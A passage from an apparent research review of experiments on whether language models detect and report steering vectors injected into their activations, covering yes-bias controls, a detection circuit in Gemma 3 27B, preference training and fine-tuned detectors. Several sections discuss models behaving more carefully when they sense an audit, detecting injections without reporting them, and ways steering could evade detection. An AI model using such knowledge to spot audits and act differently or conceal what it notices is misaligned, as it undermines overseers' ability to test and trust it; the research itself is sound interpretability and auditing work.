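Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more information about which concept was injected. They asked their model to pick the concept from a shuffled, numbered list of nine, and read its choice with the logit lens at layer 62. With the most favourable prompt, it chose "programming" correctly almost every time, "death" 89% of the time and "truth" 86% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that a trace of the concept may persist in the cache and influence the choice without the model recognising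 it as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their experiment can't rule this out.

The dispute matters less for an audit than for a theory of introspection. A model that detected only an anomaly could behave more cautiously, even if it could not identify which concept the auditor was strengthening or suppressing.

### Does injection just make the model say "yes"?

Steering could produce many of these reports even if the model detects nothing. Models normally answer "no" when asked about injected thoughts. If steering makes a model more likely to say "yes" to any question, or just less sure of its usual answer, it will produce apparent detections. Unsteered trials can't reveal this bias because steering causes it, so the experimenter has to test for it by asking the steered model a different question.

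In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) ran this control on Llama 3.1 8B and found that the bias explained all of the apparent detection. They measured the model's preference for "yes" over "no" in logits, the scores from which a model computes its probabilities. Without an injection, the preference was −3.96, which makes "yes" about 2% likely if those are the only two answers. With the strongest injection at layer 0, it rose by 3.19, which makes "yes" about 32% likely. If every rise in the preference counts as a detection, the model's accuracy is 97%. But the same injection raised the preference by 3.22 when the model was asked whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two questions had a correlation of 0.999. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), by three of the same researchers, reports the same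 pattern.

This does not carry over to the other models. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer is normally "no", and injections at strength 2 did not make it say "yes" more often. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, injection moved the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, but by up to 26 points on questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The injection therefore seems to have had some effect on answers about which the model was unsure. The largest shift for the question about injections was larger, at 39 points, but with several other prompts the questions that the model often gets wrong shifted more. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which traces such reports to a circuit in Gemma 3 27B, also concludes that a general bias towards "yes" is hard to reconcile with its results.

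Questions with obvious answers are a weak control, because steering could make "yes" more likely only in conversations about strange things happening to minds. Lederman and Mahowald used the same set-up but asked about other things. At many layers, Qwen answered that *another* model had an injected thought as often as it answered this about itself, so its reports about itself at those layers are weak evidence. Even at layer 30, where the two rates differed clearly, strong steering made it answer in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. In 16% of coherent answers, it answered that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still reported its own injections more often than any of these things, so a bias towards "yes" explains only part of the detection rate at layers like this one.

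### Asking where instead of whether

An experimenter can also ask a question that a general shift towards "yes" won't help the model answer. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, steered it on one of them, and asked which one had the injected thought. The model chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, but only when the injection was in one of the first few layers. So the model could report something about an injection, even though it had failed the yes-or-no test.

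Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, added the option "none" and injected each concept at a single token out of ten. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters identified the right token in 44% to 66% of trials, averaged over six ways of labelling the positions. The models reported an injection in 11% to 37% of trials with no injection. With random vectors of the same length, their accuracy was below chance.

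The right sentence may still be easy to find. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, trained a *probe*, a simple linear classifier outside the model, to predict the location from the last token's activation. The model, OLMo 3 32B, had to choose among nine sentences, so random guessing would be right about 11% of the time. The researchers injected vectors four times as long as a typical activation at layer 0. Half were concept vectors and half were random.

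| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe was right 37% of the time before any training, so even a transformer with random weights carries a readable trace of where it was disturbed. A model that has learned to read such traces need not have any broader ability to inspect its own processing. The 89.6% implies that the finished model located at least 79% of the random vectors, which the models of Zou and colleagues could not do. The strength of the injection may explain the difference, since Lindsey also found that random vectors had to be longer. A single accuracy figure can be misleading here too, because moving the injection from layer 0 to layer 6 cut the model's accuracy to 38%.

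### Steering or just something odd?

A model that genuinely detects something in a steered trial may be noticing only that something is unusual, not that its activations were steered. If all the other trials are ordinary, noticing anything unusual is enough to get every trial right. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated the two possibilities by adding a third kind of trial. They left the activations unchanged and put a sentence such as "You are obsessed with X" in the prompt, followed by an instruction to relate everything to X.

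When the models could answer only "injection" or "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected real injections with few false alarms, much as Claude had. But they often classified the manipulated prompts as injections too. This alone is weak evidence against them, because neither answer described what had happened. Singh and colleagues therefore added "manipulation of the text" as a third answer. Llama still chose "injection" far too often and performed near chance, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also passed the two-way test and failed the three-way one.

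Opus 4.1 did better on a related task. Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, and the model could often name the concept as a "thought" and still repeat the sentence word for word. It therefore did not simply mistake the injection for text. But the task did not require it to tell whether a concept came from an injection or from the prompt, which is where the other models failed. Only Anthropic can run that test on Claude, because it requires access to the activations.

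In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated a year's worth of these experiments on a wide range of open-weight models and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller argues that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection in these models, and that researchers with access to the leading closed models now have to show that those models are different.

The failures on the three-way test are somewhat reassuring for an auditor, because a model that can't distinguish steering from an odd prompt can't behave well only when it is steered. But a model that became more careful whenever anything seemed odd would still be more careful than usual during an audit.

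### When nobody tells the model to look

Some models detect injections and report some of them without being trained to, unlike the seven that Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned for the task. But they do so when a prompt tells them that someone may be altering their activations, and an auditor who steers a model normally has no reason to mention this.

Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 a less suggestive question, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment. The model said "yes" in 20% of 50 trials without steering and in 42% with it. Only two of the steered answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. One, under steering towards "amphitheaters", described "architectural spaces layered within my processing". The extra "yes" answers suggest that the injection had some effect on how the model judged its state, but they are far less specific than its answers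 to the original prompt.

The trace a model would need to detect an injection does not depend on the prompt. Rubin and colleagues injected random vectors into lists of sentences in three untrained networks, with no instructions or question. A probe identified the altered sentence 31.5% of the time right after the list and 21.5% of the time after 256 more tokens; chance was again 11%. However, the vectors were eight times as long as a typical activation, and the networks had not learned to use the information.

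Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests that a model may mistake an injected concept for its own. Lindsey wrote the word "bread" into one of Opus 4.1's answers, where it made no sense, and then asked about it. The model, which had not been told about injections, called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before that word, the model accepted the answer as intentional instead of becoming suspicious.

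## How Gemma 3 27B turns an injection into a report

The experiments so far only compared a model's answers with and without an injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces the steps between the injection and the answer inside Gemma 3 27B. A very large number of features respond to the injection and suppress a much smaller number that would otherwise make the model answer "no". An injection can weaken the smaller group without changing the answer, so an auditor can't conclude from a denial that there was no injection.

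### Which injections Gemma reports

The researchers used 500 concepts: Lindsey's 50 words and 450 others. They built the vectors much as Lindsey did, added them at layer 37 of Gemma's 62 with α = 4, and ran 100 trials per concept. Another language model graded the answers separately for detection and identification. In some trials, the researchers wrote the beginning of the answer ("Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about") and let Gemma finish the sentence. This *forced identification* measures whether the model can name the concept even when it would normally deny the injection.

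The average detection rate was 38.2%, but few concepts were close to the average. Gemma reported 55 concepts in at least 90% of trials and never reported 63 others. It reported "garlic" every time, once adding that it could "practically smell it", but never reported "silk", "mirrors" or "irony". In one "irony" trial, it denied the injection but compared its situation to being "a character in a philosophical joke", so the injection had evidently affected its answer.

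There were no false positives, but the prompts only used trial numbers between 1 and 10. Some numbers outside this range did cause false positives. For example, "Trial 30" reliably made Gemma report a thought about apples. When the prompt didn't mention injections and only asked whether the model noticed anything unusual, Gemma and the much larger Qwen3-235B reported fewer injections and gave more false positives.

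Detection was highest when the injection was in the middle layers, while forced identification kept improving as the injection moved towards the last layers. This suggests that detection and identification rely on mostly separate mechanisms, which fits the finding that other models often detect an injection but name the wrong concept.

### Could a single direction explain the reports?

Perhaps the vector for "garlic", unlike the one for "silk", happens to point partly in a direction that makes "yes" more likely. If so, the detection rates could be uneven without any detection mechanism. To test this, the researchers divided the concepts into 242 that Gemma reported in at least 32% of trials and 258 that it reported less often. They used the difference between the two groups' mean vectors as the candidate direction.

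Each concept vector is the sum of a part along this direction and a remainder perpendicular to it. If only the part along the direction mattered, swapping that part between the groups would swap their detection rates, and swapping the remainders would change nothing.

| Concepts | Original vectors | Part along the direction exchanged | Remainder exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often reported | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
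| Rarely reported | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Both parts mattered about equally. The chosen direction might still have been wrong, so the researchers ran a second test that doesn't depend on that choice. Suppose Gemma reports an injection *v* only when the product *w*·*v* exceeds some positive threshold, where *w* is any fixed direction. Then for two concepts A and B, Gemma could report at most one of *v*_A − *v*_B and *v*_B − *v*_A, because their products with *w* have opposite signs. But it reported both for 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of often-reported concepts, compared with 3.2% of pairs of rarely reported concepts.

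This rules out a simple threshold along one direction, but Gemma could still be responding to the size of *w*·*v* regardless of its sign. That is also unlikely, because the researchers found three more directions, at right angles to the first and to one another, and steering along any of them could also lead Gemma to report an injection.

A concept's position along the original direction still accounts for about 31% of the variation in detection rates. One end of the direction is associated with words such as "facts" and "knowledge", and the other with "confused" and "ambiguous". Steering towards the factual end makes Gemma's ordinary answers more assertive, so some of the difference between "garlic" and "silk" may come from how assertively Gemma answers rather than how well it detects the injection.

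### Gates that produce the default "no"

Besides attention heads, each transformer layer contains a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a small network that processes each token position separately. In the layers after the injection, the researchers replaced the output of one MLP or attention layer at a time with its average from unsteered runs. Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP had the largest effect, reducing detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. Replacing a whole attention layer made little difference. The layer 45 MLP was also the only component that clearly raised detection when the researchers patched its steered output into an unsteered run.

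They then broke the MLPs down into features with *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate what an MLP computes. The 200 features that pushed the answer most strongly towards "no" are the candidate *gates*. Many gates are most active without steering and weaken as the steering strength α moves away from zero in either direction. In ordinary text, the top-ranked gate is active around an emphatic "no", as in "oh no" or "a resounding no".

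Resetting the gates to their unsteered values during steered trials cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their steered values into unsteered runs made Gemma falsely report an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. The same tests on the 200 features that pushed most strongly towards "yes" had almost no effect. Gemma therefore seems to report an injection because its usual "no" becomes weaker, not because these features push it towards "yes".

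These are strong causal tests, but they leave two doubts. First, they combine features from two runs, which can be off-distribution, as Grant and colleagues showed for other kinds of patching. Second, the top gate is active around "no" in many kinds of text, so suppressing it might also weaken "no" as an answer to unrelated questions. That would be a version of the "yes" bias that explained Llama 3.1 8B's apparent detections. The tests with swapped and opposite vectors don't rule this out, because a nonlinear circuit could still produce a general bias.

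### Evidence carriers that suppress the gates

A single transcoder feature can't produce the upside-down V, because its activity can only rise or only fall as the steering strength increases. Earlier features must first respond to the two directions separately. A toy network shows how this could work. Let *s* be the strength of an injection along one axis, and let ReLU again set negative numbers to 0:

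- carrier 1 = ReLU(*s*)
- carrier 2 = ReLU(−*s*)
- gate = ReLU(3 − carrier 1 − carrier 2)

Without an injection, the gate is at 3. It falls to 1 when *s* is 2 or −2, and to 0 when *s* is 3 or −3. With enough carriers for other axes, an injection in almost any direction would lower the gate.

The researchers propose that Gemma works in a similar way, with hundreds of thousands of *evidence carriers*. Most of the top-ranked carriers are in the first few layers after the injection, while the gates are in layers 45 to 61. Some carriers relate to the injected concept. For example, a feature for geological terms responds to "granite". Others respond to interjections or informal transitions in ordinary text and become active for many concepts. The carriers vary by concept, but they feed into the same gates.

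Good evidence supports the link from carriers to gates. When the researchers reset all the carriers to their unsteered values, the top gate's activity roughly doubled, from 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950 across six concepts. Resetting features only weakly connected to the gate had little effect.

It is less clear how much the carriers contribute to the final answer. Resetting about 441,000 of them reduced detection from 38.6% to 13.8%, but the researchers had chosen these features partly because they respond to steering. Resetting so many removes much of the steering's effect on the network, so detection would probably drop a lot under almost any explanation of how it works. Copying all of them into an unsteered run raised detection to only about 10.5%.

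The circuit also doesn't show whether Gemma represents that somebody has intervened. A feature for geological terms may become active during an injection of "granite" for the same reason it does in a text about rocks, and nothing in the circuit clearly separates the two cases. This fits Gemma's failure on the three-way test of Singh and colleagues.

### Preference training makes the reports accurate

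Before Google trained Gemma to act as an assistant, the model could not tell steered trials from unsteered ones. This base version reported an injection in 39.5% to 41.7% of steered trials at strengths up to 4, and in 42.3% of unsteered trials.

To find out when the ability appears, the researchers turned to OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published versions from several stages of training. After pretraining, OLMo went through *supervised fine-tuning*, in which it learned to imitate example answers. Next came *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For a preferred answer *y*₊ and a rejected answer *y*₋, DPO minimises

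−log σ(β[*r*(*y*₊) − *r*(*y*₋)])

where *r*(*y*) is the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become than it was in a fixed reference version of the model, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers.

OLMo's base and supervised versions both raised many false alarms. OLMo first reported injections more often in steered trials than in unsteered ones after DPO, with a false-positive rate near zero. The researchers then trained the supervised version themselves on 5,000 pairs, changing one part of the method at a time.

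| Further training of the supervised version | Detection rate minus false-positive rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| Imitating the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the reference version | +12.8 |
| DPO with preferences assigned at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with preferences reversed | −21.8 |

The contrast between better and worse answers was therefore decisive, and their subject mattered much less. Training on a single subject, such as code or mathematics, always gave a positive difference, between 3.8 and 14.9 points, although none of the subjects was introspection.

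The researchers did not find out why this works, and DPO may be only part of the explanation for Gemma. When they applied DPO to Gemma's base version, the difference was at most 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for the version Google released.

The gates also seem to develop after pretraining, because the upside-down V is much weaker in Gemma's base version. The researchers measured this with transcoders made for the released version, which might represent the base version poorly. But replacing whole MLP outputs, which requires no transcoders, didn't reveal an important layer in the base version either.

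Training probably doesn't create the trace itself, though, because Rubin and colleagues could read the location of an injection from networks with random weights. Post-training may instead add a route from the trace to an accurate answer. Another researcher, commenting on the online summary of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, described a parallel with refusals. In their own experiments, base models already represented sensitive content but began refusing to discuss it only after further training.

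### How much goes unreported

Post-training also teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, and the researchers suspected that this hides some detections. They computed a *refusal direction*, the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, and removed the part of Gemma's activations along it. At α = 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the share of trials in which Gemma both reported the injection and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%.

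False positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. This increase matters, but it is far too small for the gain to come from the model saying "yes" more often in every trial. At their best settings, four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters also became better at distinguishing steered from unsteered trials. Removing a random direction of the same size usually gave no improvement.

Another experiment supports this, using DPO to train five models to prefer answers that affirmed some equivalent of internal states over answers that denied it. All five got better at telling steered from unsteered trials at α = 2, while false positives stayed near zero. Training them instead to use more emotional language produced many more false positives, so the improvement doesn't come from a more expressive style.

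The largest gain came from a *bias vector*, which the researchers trained to improve Gemma's answers and added at layer 29 in every trial. They trained it on 400 concepts and tested it on the other 100, where detection rose by 74.7 percentage points with no false positives. Since the bias vector is the same in steered and unsteered trials, it can't carry information about which trials are steered. Gemma's unchanged weights must already have been able to compute the difference.

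The bias vector did not improve Gemma's self-knowledge in general. With the vector, Gemma detected 16.1% of the answers that somebody else had written in its name, down from 36.3%. When a hint in the prompt changed its answer to an MMLU benchmark question, it mentioned the hint in 21.5% of cases, down from 37.5%. The researchers attribute this partly to the shorter, more assertive style that the vector learned from its training examples.

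Gemma's "no" is therefore weak evidence that it has not detected an injection. For example, Gemma never reported "monuments", yet the carriers partly suppressed the top gate when this concept was injected. The suppression was weaker than for "trees", which Gemma reported in 97% of trials, and apparently too weak to change the answer. Qwen provides further evidence that a model can detect an injection without reporting it, since Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found signals of injection in its intermediate layers before its final "no".

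A "yes" is much more informative than a denial. Suppose an experimenter steers half of all trials and Gemma has a detection rate of 38.2% with no false positives. Every "yes" then comes from a steered trial. About 38% of the trials without a report are also steered (0.618/(0.618 + 1)), so a denial only lowers the probability of steering from 50% to about 38%.

Making a model more willing to report injections doesn't always reveal a hidden detection. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) injected concepts into a model that processes images and text. With one prompt, the model never reported an injection until another direction was added to its activations. It then reported injections in 80% of trials and correctly reported the concept as a thought in 39%, with only one false alarm on 12 neutral images. With a different prompt, the same direction raised the false alarm rate to 83%, and the model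 invented thoughts about "apple" and "happiness". An auditor who uses this method therefore has to repeat the unsteered trials for each prompt.

### Attention heads in three smaller models

Zou and colleagues looked for the components that perform their ten-position task in Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. In this task, the model must identify which token received an injection or answer "none". They patched the outputs of the model's own attention heads rather than transcoder features, which only approximate the model's computation. They also read the answer directly from the model's first output token, so they did not need another language model to grade it.

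In each model, Zou and colleagues trained a search procedure to select two sets of 32 heads from the middle layers, one meant to suppress reports and the other to produce them. They call these *gate heads*, and each set makes up between 2.8% and 4.2% of a model's heads. They tested the first set by resetting its outputs to their uninjected values during an injected run, and the second by copying its outputs from an injected run into a run without an injection.

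| Model | "None" despite an injection | "None" after resetting gate heads | Position named without an injection | Position named after copying gate heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 37.7% | 81.5% | 10.6% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 60.7% | 37.2% | 69.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 80.7% | 12.2% | 62.6% |

One or two *router heads* in a later layer help determine which position the model names. During an injection, they attend more to the token just after the altered one. When Zou and colleagues redirected this attention to another candidate, the model named that candidate in 63% of trials in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 36% in Gemma.

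They also combined gate-head outputs from an injection at one position with router-head outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in only 3% to 5%. But the location information in the router heads was not enough to produce a report. With the gate heads reset, the models still answered "none" in 54% to 76% of injected trials, so here too a model can carry specific information about an injection and report no injection.

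The role of attention seems to contradict the results for Gemma 3 27B, where no single attention layer was critical. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the discrepancy. Zou and colleagues altered one early token, so attention heads had to carry the information to the end of the prompt. In Gemma 3 27B, the steering also covered the end of the prompt, where an MLP could respond to it directly. The gate heads are also spread over several layers, so replacing one attention layer at a time could miss their joint effect. Zou and colleagues did not study the MLPs in their three models.

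Some fine-tuned models may also have attention heads that respond to an injection. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes heads that selectively attend to an altered token, whether the injection is positive or negative. The researchers were looking for a counterpart to Gemma's gates.

The two circuits differ more clearly in what they respond to. Gemma's evidence carriers seem to cover many directions, but random vectors of the same length produced no more reports than usual in the three smaller models. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence against a general anomaly detector. They also found that the changes in the gate heads' main inputs were only 1.08 to 1.22 times larger for concepts the models located well than for concepts they located badly, but the heads' *queries*, the vectors that determine where they attend, picked up those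 changes 1.20 to 1.80 times more strongly. So, as with Claude, the vector's length isn't the only thing that matters.

These results come from a favourable selection, because Zou and colleagues kept the 300 concepts that each model located best and used one layer and one strength per model. But the same heads worked for six ways of labelling the positions, including five that the search had not used. They suggest monitoring the gate heads to see whether a model has registered an intervention, which would give an auditor a check that does not depend on the model's answer.

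### Searching for effective steering that the model does not report

If detection depends on the concept, layer and strength, an auditor might be able to choose settings that change the model's behaviour without leading it to report an injection. A prototype tool from 2026 searches for such settings. At each layer, it finds the greatest strength at which the model still writes coherently and answers simple factual questions, then tries various fractions of that strength. Another language model compares steered and unsteered answers to open-ended prompts, such as a request for a short story, and rates how strongly the concept appears.

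In Gemma 3 27B, the tool found a promising setting for "silk" at layer 29 and 85% of the maximum strength. The concept's effect on the answers scored 48% of the highest possible rating, and the measured detection rate was 0%. For "garlic", nearly every setting with an effect above 30% had a detection rate above 90%. This difference matches the earlier experiments, in which Gemma always reported "garlic" and never reported "silk".

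The search covered only three concepts, the third being "wrists", and the measurements have wide error margins. The tool also tested the three concepts on Qwen3 32B, which correctly identified the injected concept in only one of 14,040 trials, compared with an average of 31.6% in Gemma. This could mean that Qwen rarely reports injections, or that the steering was too weak, since its largest effect on Qwen's answers was only 5.6%.

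The way the tool measures detection is a more serious weakness. It starts the model's answer with a claim that it detects an injected thought, then counts a detection only if the model names the right concept, so it measures forced identification rather than detection. A model that registered a disturbance but guessed "apple" would count as having detected nothing, and such wrong guesses are common. The 0% for "silk" therefore shows only that Gemma did not name the concept. Nobody has yet checked whether its gates respond at that setting.

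## Seven models fine-tuned to report steering

The models in the earlier experiments reported only some injections, and several did so only with a favourable prompt. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested whether training could make detection more reliable. In the March 2026 version of *Steering Awareness*, whose experiments differ from those in the first version, they fine-tuned seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report injected concepts. The best model detected 95.5% of injections of concepts absent from its training. However, learning to detect steering did not help the models resist it.

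### Why detection should be learnable

The researchers expected models to learn detection easily because the statistician's test from the introduction is a simple calculation. Steering raises the average of the score *v*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*h*′ − μ(*x*)) by SNR = α√(*v*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v*) standard deviations. For example, suppose the square root is 1.5 and the statistician sets the threshold halfway between the averages with and without steering. At α = 0.5, the SNR is 0.75, and the statistician misses about 35% of steered activations and wrongly flags about 35% of natural ones. At α = 2, the SNR is 3, and both error rates fall to about 7%.

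Apart from the baseline μ(*x*), the score is just a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, and transformer layers compute such sums all the time. Training only has to find suitable weights and a rough estimate of the baseline for each prompt. Naming the concept takes a similar calculation. For each candidate vector *v_c*, the model would compute

α*v_c*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*h*′ − μ(*x*)) − ½α²*v_c*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v_c*

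and choose the concept with the highest result. The second term stops a long vector from winning just because it is long.

If this argument is right, detection should improve quickly as α grows and should depend on the direction of the added vector. Adding a different vector *u* changes the score for *v* in proportion to *v*ᵀΣ⁻¹*u*, which can be close to zero even if *u* is as long as *v*.

In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate after training was 0% at α = 0.5, 56% at α = 1 and 94% at α = 2. These rates fit the prediction about strength only loosely. If the formula were exact, the rates at α = 1 and α = 2 would imply a detection rate of about 29% at α = 0.5 and a false-positive rate of about 10%, but the model detected nothing at α = 0.5 and produced no false positives in the main test. The formula is a good reason to expect that a model can learn detection, but it doesn't closely describe what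 this model learned.

### Training on 500 concepts

The researchers computed the steering vectors much as Lindsey did, with 152 everyday words for comparison. They injected the vector at a single token, the last one of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the network. The training used 500 concepts and four kinds of example:

- In half of the examples, the model had to report the injection and name the concept.
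- In a quarter, there was an injection but the prompt suggested a different concept.
- In an eighth, there was no injection.
- In the remaining eighth, the researchers injected random noise of the same length as a concept vector, and the correct answer was that there was no injection.

They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary instructions to preserve the models' other abilities. Training made four passes over about 14,000 examples and adjusted only a small set of weights added to each model, called an *adapter*.

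The test used 121 other concepts. More than half were the words for dog, water, sun, bread and friend in 13 languages, so the test was less varied than 121 unrelated concepts would be. The repetition probably didn't inflate the results much, because in Gemma 2 9B at α = 4 the detection rate was between 87% and 95% for every group of test concepts, including specialised formats such as Python code and chess notation.

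| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Identification after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

The original models may have carried some trace of the injection despite their low detection rates before training. The main test question was "Do you detect any injected thoughts?", with no explanation of the experiment. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got a similarly low rate from a coding version of Qwen 2.5 32B until they added their explanatory document.

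After training, none of the models reported an injection on clean inputs, but with only 125 trials, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 2.4%. In a separate test of Gemma 2 9B, the false-positive rate was between 4% and 6%, depending on which token the researchers chose for the injection. The detection rate for Llama 3 8B is also uncertain. It was 43.3% in one test and 88% in another at the same depth in the network, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

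The trained models were also good at naming the concepts they detected. Going by the figures, Qwen 2.5 32B named the right concept in about 75% of the trials in which it reported an injection, and Gemma 2 9B in about 86%. The untrained models that Lederman and Mahowald tested often detected an injection but named the wrong concept.

Text in the prompt could still interfere with detection. Gemma 2 9B named the injected concept in 89% of trials when the prompt said that the injected thought was about a different concept. The rate fell to 70% when the prompt contained text about a different concept, such as praise of cats during an injection of "dog". In the remaining trials the model missed the injection, but it never reported the concept from the text as injected. This suggests that the trained model can tell an injected concept from one it has only read about, though every one of these trials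 contained an injection. An audit scenario usually contains far more text than these prompts and doesn't ask about injections, so these detection rates may not apply to audits.

### Damage to other abilities

The training lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and from 82.8% to 13.0% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Because the training left the original weights intact, the researchers could apply only part of the adapter's effect and measure the trade-off.

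| Share of the adapter's effect | Detection | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 73.9% | 82.8% |
| 50% | 43% | 70.9% | 78.1% |
| 70% | 77% | 67.0% | 66.5% |
| 90% | 100% | 58.0% | 33.2% |
| 100% | 95% | 51.1% | 13.0% |

Even at 90%, which Fonseca Rivera and Africa consider a good compromise, the model had lost more than half of its mathematical ability. At 70% it kept most of that ability and still detected about three quarters of injections.

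The Qwen models lost less than Gemma 2 9B, and other methods have improved detection with much smaller losses. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* trained Llama models to identify which of ten sentences contained an injection. With the most successful method, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MMLU fell only from 69.6% to 67.7%. The detection task was narrower, however, and the model's accuracy on it, averaged over all layers and strengths, rose from 16.8% to only 28.3%. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, adding a single bias vector also greatly improved Gemma 3 27B's detection. Gemma 2 9B's losses therefore probably result from this particular training and are not an unavoidable effect of improving detection.

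### The trained detector recognises certain directions

An auditor might compute a steering vector differently from the way it was done in training. The researchers tested whether Gemma 2 9B would still detect such a vector by comparing ten kinds, all scaled to the same length. For each kind, they measured the detection rate and the cosine similarity with the difference-in-means vectors used in training.

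| How the researchers obtained the vector | Cosine similarity with the training kind | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between averages (three methods) | 0.91 to 1.00 | 89% to 96% |
| Weights of a linear classifier (three methods) | 0.70 to 0.86 | 64% to 91% |
| Methods based on how activations vary (three methods) | 0.24 to 0.29 | 1% to 9% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

Gemma 2 9B detected at least 64% of the vectors that resembled those it was trained on and almost none of the others. It seems to have learned to recognise a particular family of directions. A model that recognised any unnatural activation should have detected many of the others too. The statistician would often find a random vector easier to detect than a concept vector of the same length, because natural activations vary little in many directions.

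Fonseca Rivera and Africa report a correlation above 0.9 between a steering method's detection rate and how similar its vectors are to those used in training. But no method has a similarity between 0.29 and 0.70, so the experiment doesn't show whether detection declines gradually across that gap or stops at a threshold. Among the methods above the gap, the relationship is weak. Vectors of the kind used in training were detected 89% of the time, less often than vectors from three similar methods.

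The researchers warn that somebody could avoid detection by using the methods based on variation. That would matter only if the resulting vectors still changed the model's behaviour as intended, but the comparison measured only detection. The first principal component of a set of activations, for example, is the direction in which they vary most. If the activations come from 17 differently worded prompts about one concept, this direction may reflect the wording more than the concept. The name of a method is also a poor guide to the vector it produces. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used principal components, but they computed them from pairs of contrasting prompts and checked that the vectors steered the model.

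These results may not extend to the vectors that auditors use. The trained models learned to recognise vectors for concepts such as "apple" and "courage". An auditor is more likely to steer a model towards a behaviour, or away from suspecting that it is being tested. Such a vector may also be a difference in means, but it could point in a direction unlike any in training. The researchers acknowledge that vectors for specific behaviours may differ systematically from those they tested.

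Another experiment suggests that trained reports can fail outside the conditions they were trained on. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* trained models to report the activity of individual neurons. After ordinary training, their reports were accurate on natural inputs, but when the researchers changed a neuron's activity directly, the reports often didn't reflect the change. The models had apparently learned to infer the activity from other signals that normally accompany it. Training on altered values largely fixed this, and the improvement carried over to new token positions, but not to neurons or layers absent from training.

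That kind of shortcut is less of a concern for the seven models fine-tuned to report steering. The same question could appear with or without an injection, so a correct "yes" had to depend on the injection or its effects. But a model could still answer "yes" because, for example, a concept was unusually prominent, without representing that somebody had changed its activations.

### Did training teach the models to ignore noise?

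Gemma 2 9B correctly denied an injection for 94% of random vectors. In the untrained Gemma 3 27B, by contrast, the circuit's evidence carriers respond to many different directions. One possible interpretation is that training creates a narrow detector where untrained models have a broad one.

However, every training example with noise had "no injection" as its correct answer, so the 94% mainly shows that Gemma 2 9B learned to ignore random vectors. This may also have affected the other results, because the model could have treated vectors that resembled neither a concept nor its absence more like noise. The low detection rates for dissimilar vectors therefore don't show what the model would have learned without the noise examples.

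Models without this fine-tuning also tend to ignore noise. Claude Opus 4.1 missed most of the random vectors that Lindsey injected, even very long ones. In experiments by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, noise of the same length as a concept vector barely changed the probability of "yes". The trained detector may therefore be narrow partly because language models already respond more to meaningful directions than to noise.

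*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* offers some support for this, because it did the opposite and trained models to report noise. Random guessing would identify which of the ten sentences contained the injection 10% of the time. The smallest Llama model (one billion parameters) averaged 9.6% accuracy before training, 14.9% after training on noise and 60.6% after training on concept vectors. Noise was evidently a poor way to teach this model to find injections. But language models can sometimes locate random vectors, as OLMo 3 32B did when the vectors were very long.

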